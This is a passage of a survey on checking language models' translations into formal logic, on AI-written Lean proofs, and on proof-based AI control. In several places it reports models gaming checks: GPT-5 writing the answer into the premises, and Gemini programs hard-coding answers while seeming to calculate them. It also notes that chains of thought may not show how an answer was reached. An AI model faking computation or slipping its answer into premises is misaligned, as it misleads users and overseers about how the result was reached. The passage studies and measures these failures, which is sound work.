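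| Dataset | Original wording, % | Varied wording, % | Varied wording with a table of concepts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.8 | 44.2 | 68.3 |
| ProverQA (first-order logic) | 86.8 | 58.2 | 76.7 |
| PrOntoQA | 90.5 | 46.4 | 87.1 |
| LogicalDeduction | 96.0 | 72.0 | 82.8 |
| ProofWriter, with Prover9 | 95.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 |
| ProofWriter, with Pyke | 83.4 | 58.8 | 78.6 |

Accuracy fell by at least 24 points on every dataset. Syntax errors hardly increased on most of them, while logic errors rose sharply. LogicalDeduction was an exception because its solver requires the translator to define every variable before using it, so an undefined second name for the same object stopped the program. This requirement turned some errors of meaning into errors the solver could report.

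In a smaller test with hand-written changes, pronouns and indirect descriptions lowered GPT-4's score the most, by about 27 points on average, while synonyms lowered it by about 22. Some of the drop may come from rewrites that slightly altered the meaning, although raters gave the datasets average scores of 4.2 to 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the logic.

The last column shows a remedy called MenTaL. The model keeps a table of expressions that refer to the same concept and assigns each concept one symbol. When it reads "pupil", it looks for an existing entry such as "student" before creating a new symbol. Telling the model to be consistent and giving it examples had produced no significant improvement, so writing the table down seems to matter. The table also lets a reader see that the model treated "student" and "pupil" as the same, and object if the text distinguishes them.

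Translation still causes trouble for models much newer than GPT-4. *HyperLogic* contains long logic problems in Chinese. On its 100 hardest, none of seven leading models from 2026 scored above 16% without tools. When they could write and run code, the best reached 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which the model mistranslated a rule and the solver returned a precise answer to the wrong problem. Translation is not the only reason for the remaining failures, because the models also had to choose a method and search a huge number of possibilities.

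### Comparing independent translations

Software cannot compare a formula directly with what a writer meant. It can only compare the formula with something else, such as another formula or a second reading of the text, so it will miss any error the two share.

One option is to have two models translate the question separately and accept an answer only if both translations lead to it. If each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the questions and be wrong on about 1.2% of those. This method uses agreement as the standard of correct meaning, so it depends on the models making different mistakes.

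*HyperLogic* provides a good test because its creators needed reliable answers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated the problems into logical constraints, and solvers computed the answers. A human expert, helped by AI agents, then compared the translations with the original text:

| Result of the audit | When the two answers agreed, % | When they disagreed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations were sound | 58.7 | 9.5 (same answer in different notation) |
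| One translation needed correction | – | 81.1 |
| Both translations needed correction | 27.0 | 5.3 |
| The text was ambiguous | 14.3 | 4.2 |

Disagreement nearly always pointed to a real fault, but agreement was much weaker evidence that the translations were right. When two models from different companies gave the same answer, both translations still needed correction in 27.0% of the audited questions. A faulty translation can still give the right answer, so the rate of wrong answers may have been lower, but the errors were clearly not independent.

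Using the same model twice also has this weakness. LINC takes a vote among ten translations, which can remove occasional errors but not a misreading that the model makes nearly every time.

### Translating back into ordinary language

Another option is to turn the formula back into a sentence, which a user who can't read logic could compare with the original. If the formula for the reviewers comes back as "there is one paper that every reviewer read", the user can see which meaning the translator chose. But the user couldn't tell from "every reviewer read a paper", because that sentence is ambiguous again.

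Clark and Katz tested automatic versions of this method on correct formulas and on formulas with one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication. One version translates the formula into English, translates the English into a new formula, and has a solver check whether the two formulas are equivalent. On ProofWriter, it accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the wrong ones. On LongFaithCheck, their own set of longer sentences, it rejected nearly all formulas, correct or wrong.

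The poor result on ProofWriter makes sense because the loop compares the new formula with the one under test and never uses the original sentence. If a formula reverses an implication and the model describes it accurately, the new formula will also be reversed, and the two will match despite the error.

Another version does use the original, comparing the English sentences clause by clause. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, this version was right about 98% of the time on PrOntoQA but only about 64% of the time on LongFaithCheck. Asking the same model directly whether a formula matched its sentence was no safer. On LongFaithCheck, the model accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. All the models in these tests had about seven billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may judge better, though the judge that missed the design by Max was Claude Opus 4.5.

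### Checking formulas against a grammar

FOL-Proof itself avoids using a language model to judge the translation. For each sentence, it works as follows:

1. Software checks that the language model's formula is well formed.
2. A parser analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules for English, and returns every analysis it finds, up to a limit.
3. A second program works out the possible orders of words such as "every", "a" and "not".
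4. Fixed rules turn each analysis into a formula.
5. The solver Z3 looks for a situation in which the language model's formula and one of these formulas differ in truth value. If there is none, the two are equivalent, and FOL-Proof certifies the translation.

If no formula matches and the search was complete, FOL-Proof rejects the translation. If the search was incomplete or reached a construction the rules don't cover, FOL-Proof gives no verdict. For "every reviewer read a paper", it would certify both formulas.

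In tests with deliberate errors, FOL-Proof rejected every wrong formula. Clark and Katz then used it as a filter in front of a solver, which answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and all the premises. The solver made no mistakes, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker, a similar dataset. A single uncertified sentence blocks a problem, so problems with longer texts are more likely to go unanswered.

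A translation counts as correct if it can be derived from the grammar and the rules that turn the grammar's analyses into formulas. A certificate therefore shows that the sentence can have this meaning, but not that the writer intended it. For example, FOL-Proof certified some translations of "some A is not P" that amounted to "no A is P", a reading that the grammar allows but hardly anyone would intend.

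FOL-Proof also checks each sentence separately and matches names only with that sentence's own words. It would therefore accept `Student` in one sentence and `Pupil` in another, and would not detect that the formulas had lost the connection between the two. It would also not certify a formula that used `Student` for "pupil", which is what MenTaL recommends. It cannot check a formula about the density of an apple either, since no sentence in the question mentions it.

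The perfect scores come from controlled English. Each dataset needed its own settings for names and sentence patterns. The researchers developed these settings with a language model's help and tested them partly on cases from the datasets. They acknowledge that the current rules cover only a fragment of English, and long sentences can have thousands of analyses.

The grammar's readings can also help repair a translation. A model told only to try again fixed 4.8% of 500 rejected formulas within three attempts. A short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest acceptable formulas raised it to 62.6%. In that last case the model could largely copy the right formula, so much of the translation came from the grammar.

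### Limiting what the model may write

In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to stop a model from writing the answer into the premises. Their system divides the terms in a set of rules into those that appear in a rule's conclusion and those that appear only in conditions. The model may use only the second group to state facts.

In the parcel example, the conclusions of the rules are that the parcel can go out today (P) and that a vehicle is available (Q). The model could report that a driver is on duty, that a courier can collect the parcel, or that the van or the car is working. It could not state P or Q, which only the solver may derive. This blocks the trick GPT-5 used most often, whatever the model tries to write.

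A biased model could still produce the answer it is biased toward by falsely reporting that a courier can collect the parcel. Some versions of CPUNeSy therefore add two more checks. They translate the question twice and give no answer if the results disagree, and they use a language model to check the facts against the source text. The apple's density would fail a strict version of the second check unless a source document stated it.

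The team tested these measures on 240 multi-step legal questions. A solver with one translation and no extra checks got 98.8% right. With the restricted terms and two translations, the system answered 233 questions, all correctly, and gave no answer to the other seven, for a score of 97.1%. Most of the improvement over chain of thought came from the solver, and the checks mainly replaced wrong answers with no answer. In these runs, the team used a prompt to specify which terms the model should use. They tested the software barrier afterwards by inserting forbidden conclusions into saved outputs.

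Checking facts against the source is less dependable, because it relies on a language model's reading of that source. On ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract supports a given statement, 252 wrong answers from a DeepSeek model passed the comparison of two translations. The source check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. For a model called Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. Li and colleagues note that the checker may misread the source in the same way as the translator.

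### Separating the translator from the answer

Another way to limit bias is to control what the translator sees. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, apply this idea to checking a chain of thought. If a robot's planned route crosses a forbidden square, a translator that sees the plan might leave out the rule about forbidden squares, so that the plan looks valid. VeryTrace divides the work to prevent this:

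1. A language model reads the question without the chain of thought and lists the facts, assumptions, constraints and goal.
2. A language model then translates the chain into a series of steps, each with its inputs. "Twice 15" becomes a calculation that software can run.
3. Software redoes the calculations, checks that each step uses only earlier results, and tests any constraint that it can run as code.
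4. A language model judges the parts that software cannot check, one step at a time.
5. If a step fails, the original model receives a report on that step and revises its reasoning.

The list from the first stage is the standard for correct meaning. The translator can't trim it to suit the chain of thought. But if the first model misreads the question, the later checks will enforce the misreading. Zhong and colleagues report better accuracy in competition maths, robot planning and family relationships, and their tests suggest that the separation helps most with long chains and mathematics.

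The same principle would help with questions that have no chain of thought to check. A system could translate the premises before it reveals what the user wants to know, which would make it harder to choose premises that fit an answer. This would not help if the premises contained the hint.

### Deciding whether the translation or the reasoning is at fault

When a formal check fails, the reasoning may be wrong or it may have been mistranslated. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell these apart. A language model translates each step of a chain of thought into Prolog twice, once directly and once after restating the step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions. Software then compares the two translations. If they differ a lot, or if the fault disappears after a small rewrite that still fits the text, SymDiag attributes the failure to the translation.

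Otherwise, it tests by refutation whether the step follows from the earlier premises and the constraints. If the step doesn't follow, the solver can produce a counterexample, such as values that make the premises true but the step's claim false.

On 240 hand-checked chains, SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of defective chains a method finds with the share of flagged chains that are actually defective. It did better than a language model asked to judge the chains, but is far from reliable. Cui and colleagues call a chain "faithful" if its answer is right and its steps have no defect, so their score measures correctness rather than whether the chain produced the answer.

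Cui and colleagues report that repeated feedback cut translation errors from 20.1% to almost zero. That figure counts programs with invalid syntax, which Prolog would have reported anyway. To detect errors of meaning, their method again checks whether two translations agree, but here the same model writes both. If the model misreads a step in the same way twice, the method will treat the translation mistake as an error in the reasoning, or accept a step that the text doesn't justify.

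### Asking about particular situations

The audit behind *HyperLogic* relied partly on a test in which software generates specific situations that a translation permits and describes them in ordinary words. A checker then reads the original text, looking for a sentence that rules out one of these situations. If there is one, the translation has left out a rule.

To find rules that the translator invented, the software removes one constraint at a time and finds the situations that become possible. Suppose a translator uses the ∃y formula for "every reviewer read a paper". Removing it permits situations such as the one where Dana read only paper 1 and Eli read only paper 2. If the reader thinks the sentence allows this, the formula was too strict. The reader doesn't have to know any logic, or even notice that the sentence was ambiguous.

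The test of a correct translation is then a reader's judgement about a particular case, which is probably as close as any check can come to what the user meant. But the reader sees only the situations the software chooses, and a long problem permits too many to show them all. The hardest problems in *HyperLogic* average about 8,700 Chinese characters. Zhang and colleagues warn that shared misreadings may remain in the published answers even after two translations, automatic checks and an expert's review.

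## What a machine-checked proof shows about the reasoning behind it

Software can establish almost beyond doubt whether a proof of a formal statement is valid, provided the statement means what its author intended. In 2026, mathematicians accepted an AI-written proof on this basis before anyone understood it. A valid proof shows that its conclusion is true, but it may not show how the AI found the proof.

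### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, includes one. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls Lean the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a lot of verified mathematics.

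The burst-pipe example has a very short proof in Lean. As before, p means that the pipe has burst, q that the cellar is flooded, and r that the boiler is off.

```
theorem boiler_off (p q r : Prop)
    (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) (hqr : q → r) : r :=
  hqr (hpq hp)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It assumes p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", gives these assumptions the names `hp`, `hpq` and `hqr`, and concludes r. The last line is the proof. Lean's checker, called the kernel, tests it from the inside out:

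1. `hpq` turns any proof of p into a proof of q. `hp` is a proof of p, so `hpq hp` is a proof of q.
2. `hqr` turns any proof of q into a proof of r, so `hqr (hpq hp)` is a proof of r, as the statement requires.

If the author had written `hqr hp`, Lean would have rejected it, because `hqr` needs a proof of q and `hp` only proves p.

The author could also replace the last line with `by simp_all`, which makes Lean search for a proof. The search software is far more complicated than the kernel and may contain mistakes, but the kernel still checks any proof the software finds. Someone who reads `by simp_all` learns that the theorem is true without seeing any argument for it.

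If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, plus any axioms the proof uses. Acceptance doesn't depend on how the proof was produced. A model could have deduced `hqr (hpq hp)`, copied it from a textbook or tried random combinations until one passed, and the file would be the same.

People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the model. In the talk *Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), emphasises that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof and check it with other software. This independent check matters because Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through.

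### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

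The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error, because the kernel would have rejected the faulty step. The three withdrawals can't show how many other errors remain in the manuscripts without code, because nobody had checked them all in a day.

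Having some Lean code is also not the same as having a proof of the paper's main result. Buzzard recommends asking four questions about AI-generated code:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first question is whether the Lean statement correctly translates the paper's theorem, which the kernel can't check. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have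 assumed it had.

Even when the code proves the right theorem, its argument may differ from the one in the paper, much as Faithful CoT's comments could fail to match its programs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof released with the result does not correspond to the written one, so the written proof may contain an error that the Lean code avoids.

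### What the proofs teach about mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. He made it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it.

Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that the proof was correct. All four of Buzzard's questions had good answers:

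- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. For two of these checkers there is also a mathematical guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that no false proof can get past them.

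Before this certification, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The certification is strong evidence that the proof is correct, but it did not make the proof easier to understand. The Lean and Mathlib communities themselves look forward to future work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

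A reader could in principle trace any line of the code back to the axioms, but 17 million lines are far too many to work through. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), a written version would run to 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expected most of the material to be unnecessary. Even a reader who finished it might struggle to tell which ideas are essential.

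A formal proof can also be short enough to study. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a paper and a Lean proof that settle the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and an operator is a rule for moving its points. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. A Claude model built an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no.

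Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026) rebuilt the proof independently. Its 3,753 lines of Lean passed three checkers and used only Lean's three standard axioms. The auditors also removed the word "closed" from the formal statement, which makes the statement false, and Lean rejected the proof.

The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction, so readers can study the operator and see why each attempt to find an invariant subspace fails. The Lean proof gives them certainty about the result, but they will probably learn more about the mathematics from the paper and Badea's explanation.

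The third large example lies somewhere in between. Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026.

| Result | Lean code | What people could read besides the code |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | No paper at the time of release |
| Invariant subspace problem | 3,753 lines | Anthropic's paper and Badea's explanation |

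Mathematicians already understood why Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so the machine-checked proof mainly added certainty. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Some of these may be useful in other proofs, even if no one reads the whole proof.

### What the proofs teach about the model

A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, the order in which the model found the steps, and its reasons for trying them. Torres notes that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the Riemann proof, while OpenAI's model produced most of its October results from a single prompt. The kernel checks both in the same way, so its approval doesn't show how much human guidance the model received.

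Anthropic had to publish a separate document to show some of Claude's process on Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* contains a timeline of the eleven-day run and verbatim excerpts from Claude's reasoning. The excerpts are chains of thought, so the doubts about whether such text is faithful apply to them too. The kernel checked only the proof, not the excerpts. Anthropic also chose which excerpts to include.

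A Lean proof faithfully explains the kernel's verdict, because the kernel computed that verdict from the proof alone. It also correctly explains why the theorem holds, but it need not faithfully explain how the model arrived at the theorem. Similarly, the system that remembered the 13 from a 5-12-13 triangle printed a valid derivation that didn't show how the system had found the answer.

For many purposes, a valid proof is enough. If a checker has accepted a proof that the triangle's perimeter is 30 cm, the user can rely on the answer whether it came from calculation, memory or a stray note. Whether the proof reflects how the system reached its answer matters when the user wants to predict what the system will do on the next question, particularly if that answer will come without a proof. A model that copies from stray notes will be wrong whenever the note is wrong, and a valid proof of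 an earlier answer doesn't show whether the model copied it.

### Checking an explanation of a program

Most answers from models come with a prose explanation instead of a formal proof. Some researchers translate the explanation into a formal language and check it with a solver. The solver doesn't produce the answer by executing the explanation, but the check may still catch a bad argument.

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, did this for questions about computer programs. An agent built on Google's Gemini models searches the code and explains its answer. A language model turns the agent's claims into Datalog facts, and a solver tests them. With ⇒ for "entails", a sound explanation has to satisfy two conditions:

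- what the code really does ⇒ the agent's claims
- the agent's claims ⇒ the property in question

The system tests only the second. Sistla and colleagues left the first for future work.

The first task was to explain 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. The solver accepted an explanation if its facts included a variable without a value, a place where the program used a value, and a flow of data from one to the other. The agent tried each bug five times, and human judges found 88 of the 100 explanations valid.

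The solver confirmed only 18 of those 88, mostly because the translation had left out facts that the prose contained. Running the translation five times and pooling the facts raised the number to 36, with at least one confirmed explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. None of the 12 invalid explanations passed.

That is a good record, but the design doesn't guarantee it. Sistla and colleagues argue that pooling is safe in practice because the formal check will catch any inconsistent facts. However, the condition only requires that suitable facts exist, so an extra fact can only change a "don't know" to a "yes". If the agent or the translator invented a flow of data between two lines, the solver would accept it, because it never compares the facts with the program.

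The second task was to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. In one pair, a loop read a character and then checked that its position was within the text, while the other loop checked the position first. The first version can read memory that it shouldn't. The agent called them equivalent, but the solver detected the difference in order. The results for all 20 pairs were:

| Agent's answer | Verifier's response | Pairs |
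|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 9 |
| Wrong | Caught the error | 6 |
| Wrong | Missed the error | 2 |
| Right | Wrongly disagreed | 3 |

The verifier caught six of the agent's eight errors, but it was very cautious. For example, it treats functions with different names as different, and it called 17 of the 20 pairs "not equivalent". A verifier that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors. The real one did better only because it also correctly identified three equivalent pairs.

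We also learn less about the agent's reasoning from this task than from the first one. The translator worked from the code the agent had found, and the solver derived its own answer from the resulting facts, so the process was closer to a second opinion on the answer than to a check of the agent's argument.

### Checking an explanation of a moral judgement

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) applied a similar check to arguments in ordinary language, many of them about medical ethics. In one example, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Two further premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that one ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the patient was not competent to refuse, so the refusal is not an autonomous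 decision and the reason to treat still stands.

With *p* for the premises, *e* for the explanation and *h* for the hypothesis, the explanation counts as valid if

*p* ∪ *e* ⊨ *h*

which means that the premises and the explanation together entail the hypothesis. The system tests this as follows:

1. A language model translates all three into formulas.
2. Software checks the grammar and makes sure that the premises and explanation don't contradict each other, since contradictory statements would entail any hypothesis.
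3. The theorem prover Isabelle tries to derive the hypothesis.
4. If it fails, the language model sees the step that failed and rewrites the explanation. It can do this up to three times.

The researchers tried two language models and four logics on 103 examples. The best combination, GPT-4o with the logic KD, produced a valid explanation for 77.67% of them. KD has a built-in rule that anything obligatory is permitted. In first-order logic, the translator has to add that rule as a premise before Isabelle can conclude that someone who must submit an assignment may submit it. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors than the logics designed for obligations and worked best for everyday reasoning, but fewer explanations passed with it overall. Whether an explanation passes therefore depends partly on which logic the researchers chose.

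The rewriting step makes the final explanation more complete, but it is a poor guide to how a model reached a judgement, because the hypothesis is fixed and the model keeps changing the reasons until they support it. A rewrite may only state an assumption that everyone had taken for granted, but it could also add the disputed point itself. For example, adding "You ought to treat confused patients who refuse life-saving care" would complete the proof at once, and Isabelle cannot check whether that premise is true.

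These two systems are still useful for finding gaps, because they show an engineer or a doctor which step failed. But a passed check shows only that the translated claims support the answer. To find out whether the model's answer depended on those claims, researchers would need to edit them and see whether the answer changes, as Somov and colleagues did with rubrics.

### Resting safety on proof

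Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only way to guarantee control over AI more capable than people is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by humans. Part of their plan resembles INTERPRETER, the system that replaced a game-playing network with a readable program. AI tools would extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as conventional code, and prove that the code meets the requirements. A simple checker would then verify the proof.

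Machine-checked proofs are attractive because nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof. However capable an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible. This argument holds even without a faithful account of how the AI designed the code, because the proof is about the code.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the property someone specified, in the world as they modelled it. Engineers might prove that a self-driving car brakes whenever its detector reports a cyclist. The car could still hit a cyclist the detector missed. To prove that it never hits one, they would need a formal description of cyclists, cameras, roads and weather, and the proof would apply to real traffic only as far as that description was accurate.

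Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to start with requirements that are easier to state, such as an AI that stops working after a set date or outside a set area. They would also extend the proofs from software to hardware, including devices that detect tampering. This narrows the gap considerably, because a date is much easier to define than a cyclist. Some gap remains, because "provably impossible" still means impossible if the chip behaves as modeled, and an attacker could look for cases where it doesn't. To produce the proof, though, the designers must at least write down their assumptions, which other people can then test.

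The proposal also depended on AI becoming good enough to write the proofs, which looks much more realistic than it did in 2023. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Those libraries were already conventional programs, so Claude's proofs don't address the much harder problem of turning what a large network has learned into code that anyone could verify.

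## How far structured reasoning scales

Turning a large network into verified code would be an extreme test of structured reasoning, but much smaller tasks are already difficult for it. The case for structured representations assumes that the solver computes the answer from the representation alone, the representation has an exact meaning, it expresses the user's question, and a person can inspect it. Meeting all four assumptions is hard because many questions do not fit a formal language, a solver's search can take too long, someone has to supply the rules and facts, and the finished representation may be too long to read.

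Several recent systems reduce one of these costs, usually by giving up part of a premise.

### Choosing when to write a program

There is no agreed formal definition of a sincere apology or a fair summary, so a solver cannot determine whether a text contains one. A language model will still write a program for such a question if asked, but the program may contribute nothing to the answer.

*Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker et al., 2025) measured how often this happens with Program of Thoughts, the early method in which a model writes Python for each question. Even on tasks that suit programs, more than half of the programs Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote simply contained the answer. One question asked how many large objects in a picture were in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. The program described the picture in comments, set two counts to 2 and 1, and output 3, but the right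 answer was 1.

Their own system, PIPS (per-instance program synthesis), first decides whether a program is suitable:

1. The language model gives itself ten scores between 0 and 1, for example on how easy the problem is to formalise and how likely the code is to run. A simple classifier uses the scores to choose between a program and a chain of thought.
2. If it chooses a program, the model extracts the relevant objects and facts from the question into a structured list.
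3. The model writes a program that takes this list as its input.
4. An interpreter and a language model check the program for hard-coded answers, unfinished code, syntax errors and results of the wrong type. If they find a fault, the model revises the list or the program.

The answer is *y* = *P*(*c*(*x*)), where *x* is the question, *c* is the extraction and *P* is the program. This resembles hiding a scheduling problem's values from the translator, but is weaker because the model still has access to the whole question while it writes *P*.

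Stein and colleagues tested PIPS on 30 sets of questions and compared methods by harmonic mean, an average that a few low scores pull down sharply. PIPS beat Program of Thoughts by 8.6 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.7 with o4-mini and 0.8 with GPT-4.1-mini. It also cut the number of programs with hard-coded answers by up to 75.6%. Replacing a hard-coded answer with a real calculation raised accuracy by only 5.2 points on the affected questions, compared with 20.0 points for fixing a syntax error. Replacing hard-coded answers matters more to someone who wants an explanation than to someone who only wants the answer.

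PIPS is less impressive at choosing between methods. On about a quarter of the questions, exactly one of the two methods gave the right answer, and PIPS picked that method 65.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

PIPS can handle more problems because it doesn't always require a solver to compute the answer. When it chooses a chain of thought, it runs no program, and all the doubts about chains of thought apply. This is still better than a program with the answer written into it, provided that the system tells the user which method it used. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that even when PIPS runs a program, nothing guarantees that it has translated the question correctly into the structured list.

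The range of structured reasoning also depends on whether a translator can write kinds of programs it has not seen before. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) trained models on arithmetic programs with at most six operators, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Each model was given 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write the program that produced them. Performance fell by more than 30% when the program's structure was outside the range of the training examples.

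That result is probably weak evidence about the strongest models, which learn from far more varied code. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for one of the best-studied problems in computer science. A model that can do this isn't limited to programs it has already seen, though it may still choose the wrong program for an ordinary question.

### Programs that call neural networks

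Perception is a harder limit, because no one knows how to write readable code that recognises a muffin. Some Program of Thoughts programs tried to work from the pixels with image-processing libraries. One was meant to look for a colour inside a rectangle whose coordinates the model had guessed, but it failed because the image file it tried to open did not exist.

Two earlier systems offered a way around this. In VisProg (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), a language model writes a short program whose lines call ready-made neural networks, such as an object detector. ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) does the same in ordinary Python. To work out how many muffins each child in a photograph can have, the program finds the muffins and the children, counts both and divides.

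These programs lose some of the exact meaning that a formal language is supposed to have. Division has a fixed definition, but `find("muffin")` means whatever the detector returns, and the program doesn't show why the detector returned it. Parse graphs have the same limitation with their leaf detectors. The programs are still useful because, when an answer is wrong, a user can look at the regions the detector returned and see whether it missed a muffin or the program divided the wrong numbers.

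The more a program leaves to the networks, the less it explains. ViperGPT's programs can also pass a question about an image to a network that answers in words. A program that passed on the user's entire question would run without showing any of the reasoning behind the answer, just as `print(30)` doesn't show how 30 was calculated.

### Logic that tolerates contradictions

Brittleness also limits the range of problems formal logic can handle. One wrong formula can contradict the rest, and one missing fact can leave the answer uncertain. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents SSR, a system designed to keep reasoning in both cases.

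SSR gives each formula φ a weight

*w*(φ) = exp(−*H*(φ))

where *H* measures how uncertain the language model was, on average, about each piece of text as it wrote the formula. If the formulas contradict each other, SSR keeps the consistent subset with the largest total weight.

Suppose the translator of the burst-pipe example mistakenly adds "not q", and the weights are:

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
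| p (the pipe has burst) | 0.9 |
| if p then q (the cellar is flooded) | 0.8 |
| if q then r (the boiler is off) | 0.9 |
| not q (mistaken) | 0.5 |

Removing "not q" restores consistency and keeps a total weight of 2.6, more than any other removal. The remaining formulas correctly entail r. But if the model had been confident in its mistake and "not q" had a weight of 0.95, SSR would drop "if p then q" instead, and r would no longer follow. A model's confidence in its wording is only a rough guide to whether the formula is correct. The weights also added little in practice. Giving every formula the same weight lowered the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 1.5 points on ProofWriter, by 0.5 points on FOLIO and not at all on the other two datasets.

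When a fact is missing, SSR looks for a single fact that would settle the question and asks the language model whether the text or common sense supports it. In the problem about Harry and *Walden*, SSR could supply the missing fact that Harry is a person. But the translator also left out that *Walden* is a book, and SSR can supply only one missing fact.

SSR weakens the assumption that the representation expresses the user's question, because the solver may answer a version of the question with one premise deleted. A careful system could show the user what it deleted. SSR also falls back on a chain of thought if more than one formula is malformed, so the solver doesn't always compute the answer.

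The resulting explanations are right less often than the answers. With GPT-5.4, SSR answered 78.1% of the FOLIO questions correctly but produced a fully correct chain of reasoning for only 42.2%. Wang, Wei and colleagues counted a chain as fully correct only if the answer was right and every step was properly justified. By the same measure, a method that used a solver to check ordinary chains of thought scored 23.4%.

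### How search grows with the size of a problem

A solver can take too long even when its formulas are perfect. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of "or" statements with at most three parts each, such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to decide whether they can all be true together. With *n* letters, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to consider.

Good algorithms skip most of these combinations. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307ⁿ)*, a page in a list of open problems, puts the record as of August 2026 at about 1.307ⁿ steps. That is a huge improvement, but the number still grows exponentially:

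| Letters | 2ⁿ | 1.307ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 45,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.8 × 10²³ |

At a billion steps a second, the better algorithm would need about seven minutes for 100 letters and nearly six million years for 200. These are worst-case times, but many lists with thousands of letters are easy.

First-order logic is harder in principle, because no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order formulas, whether a conclusion follows. A prover such as Prover9 therefore needs a time limit, and a system that reports "uncertain" when time runs out may have stopped before finding a proof that exists.

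### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists long suspected that 3-SAT requires exponential time. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs 2ᶜⁿ time in the worst case, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

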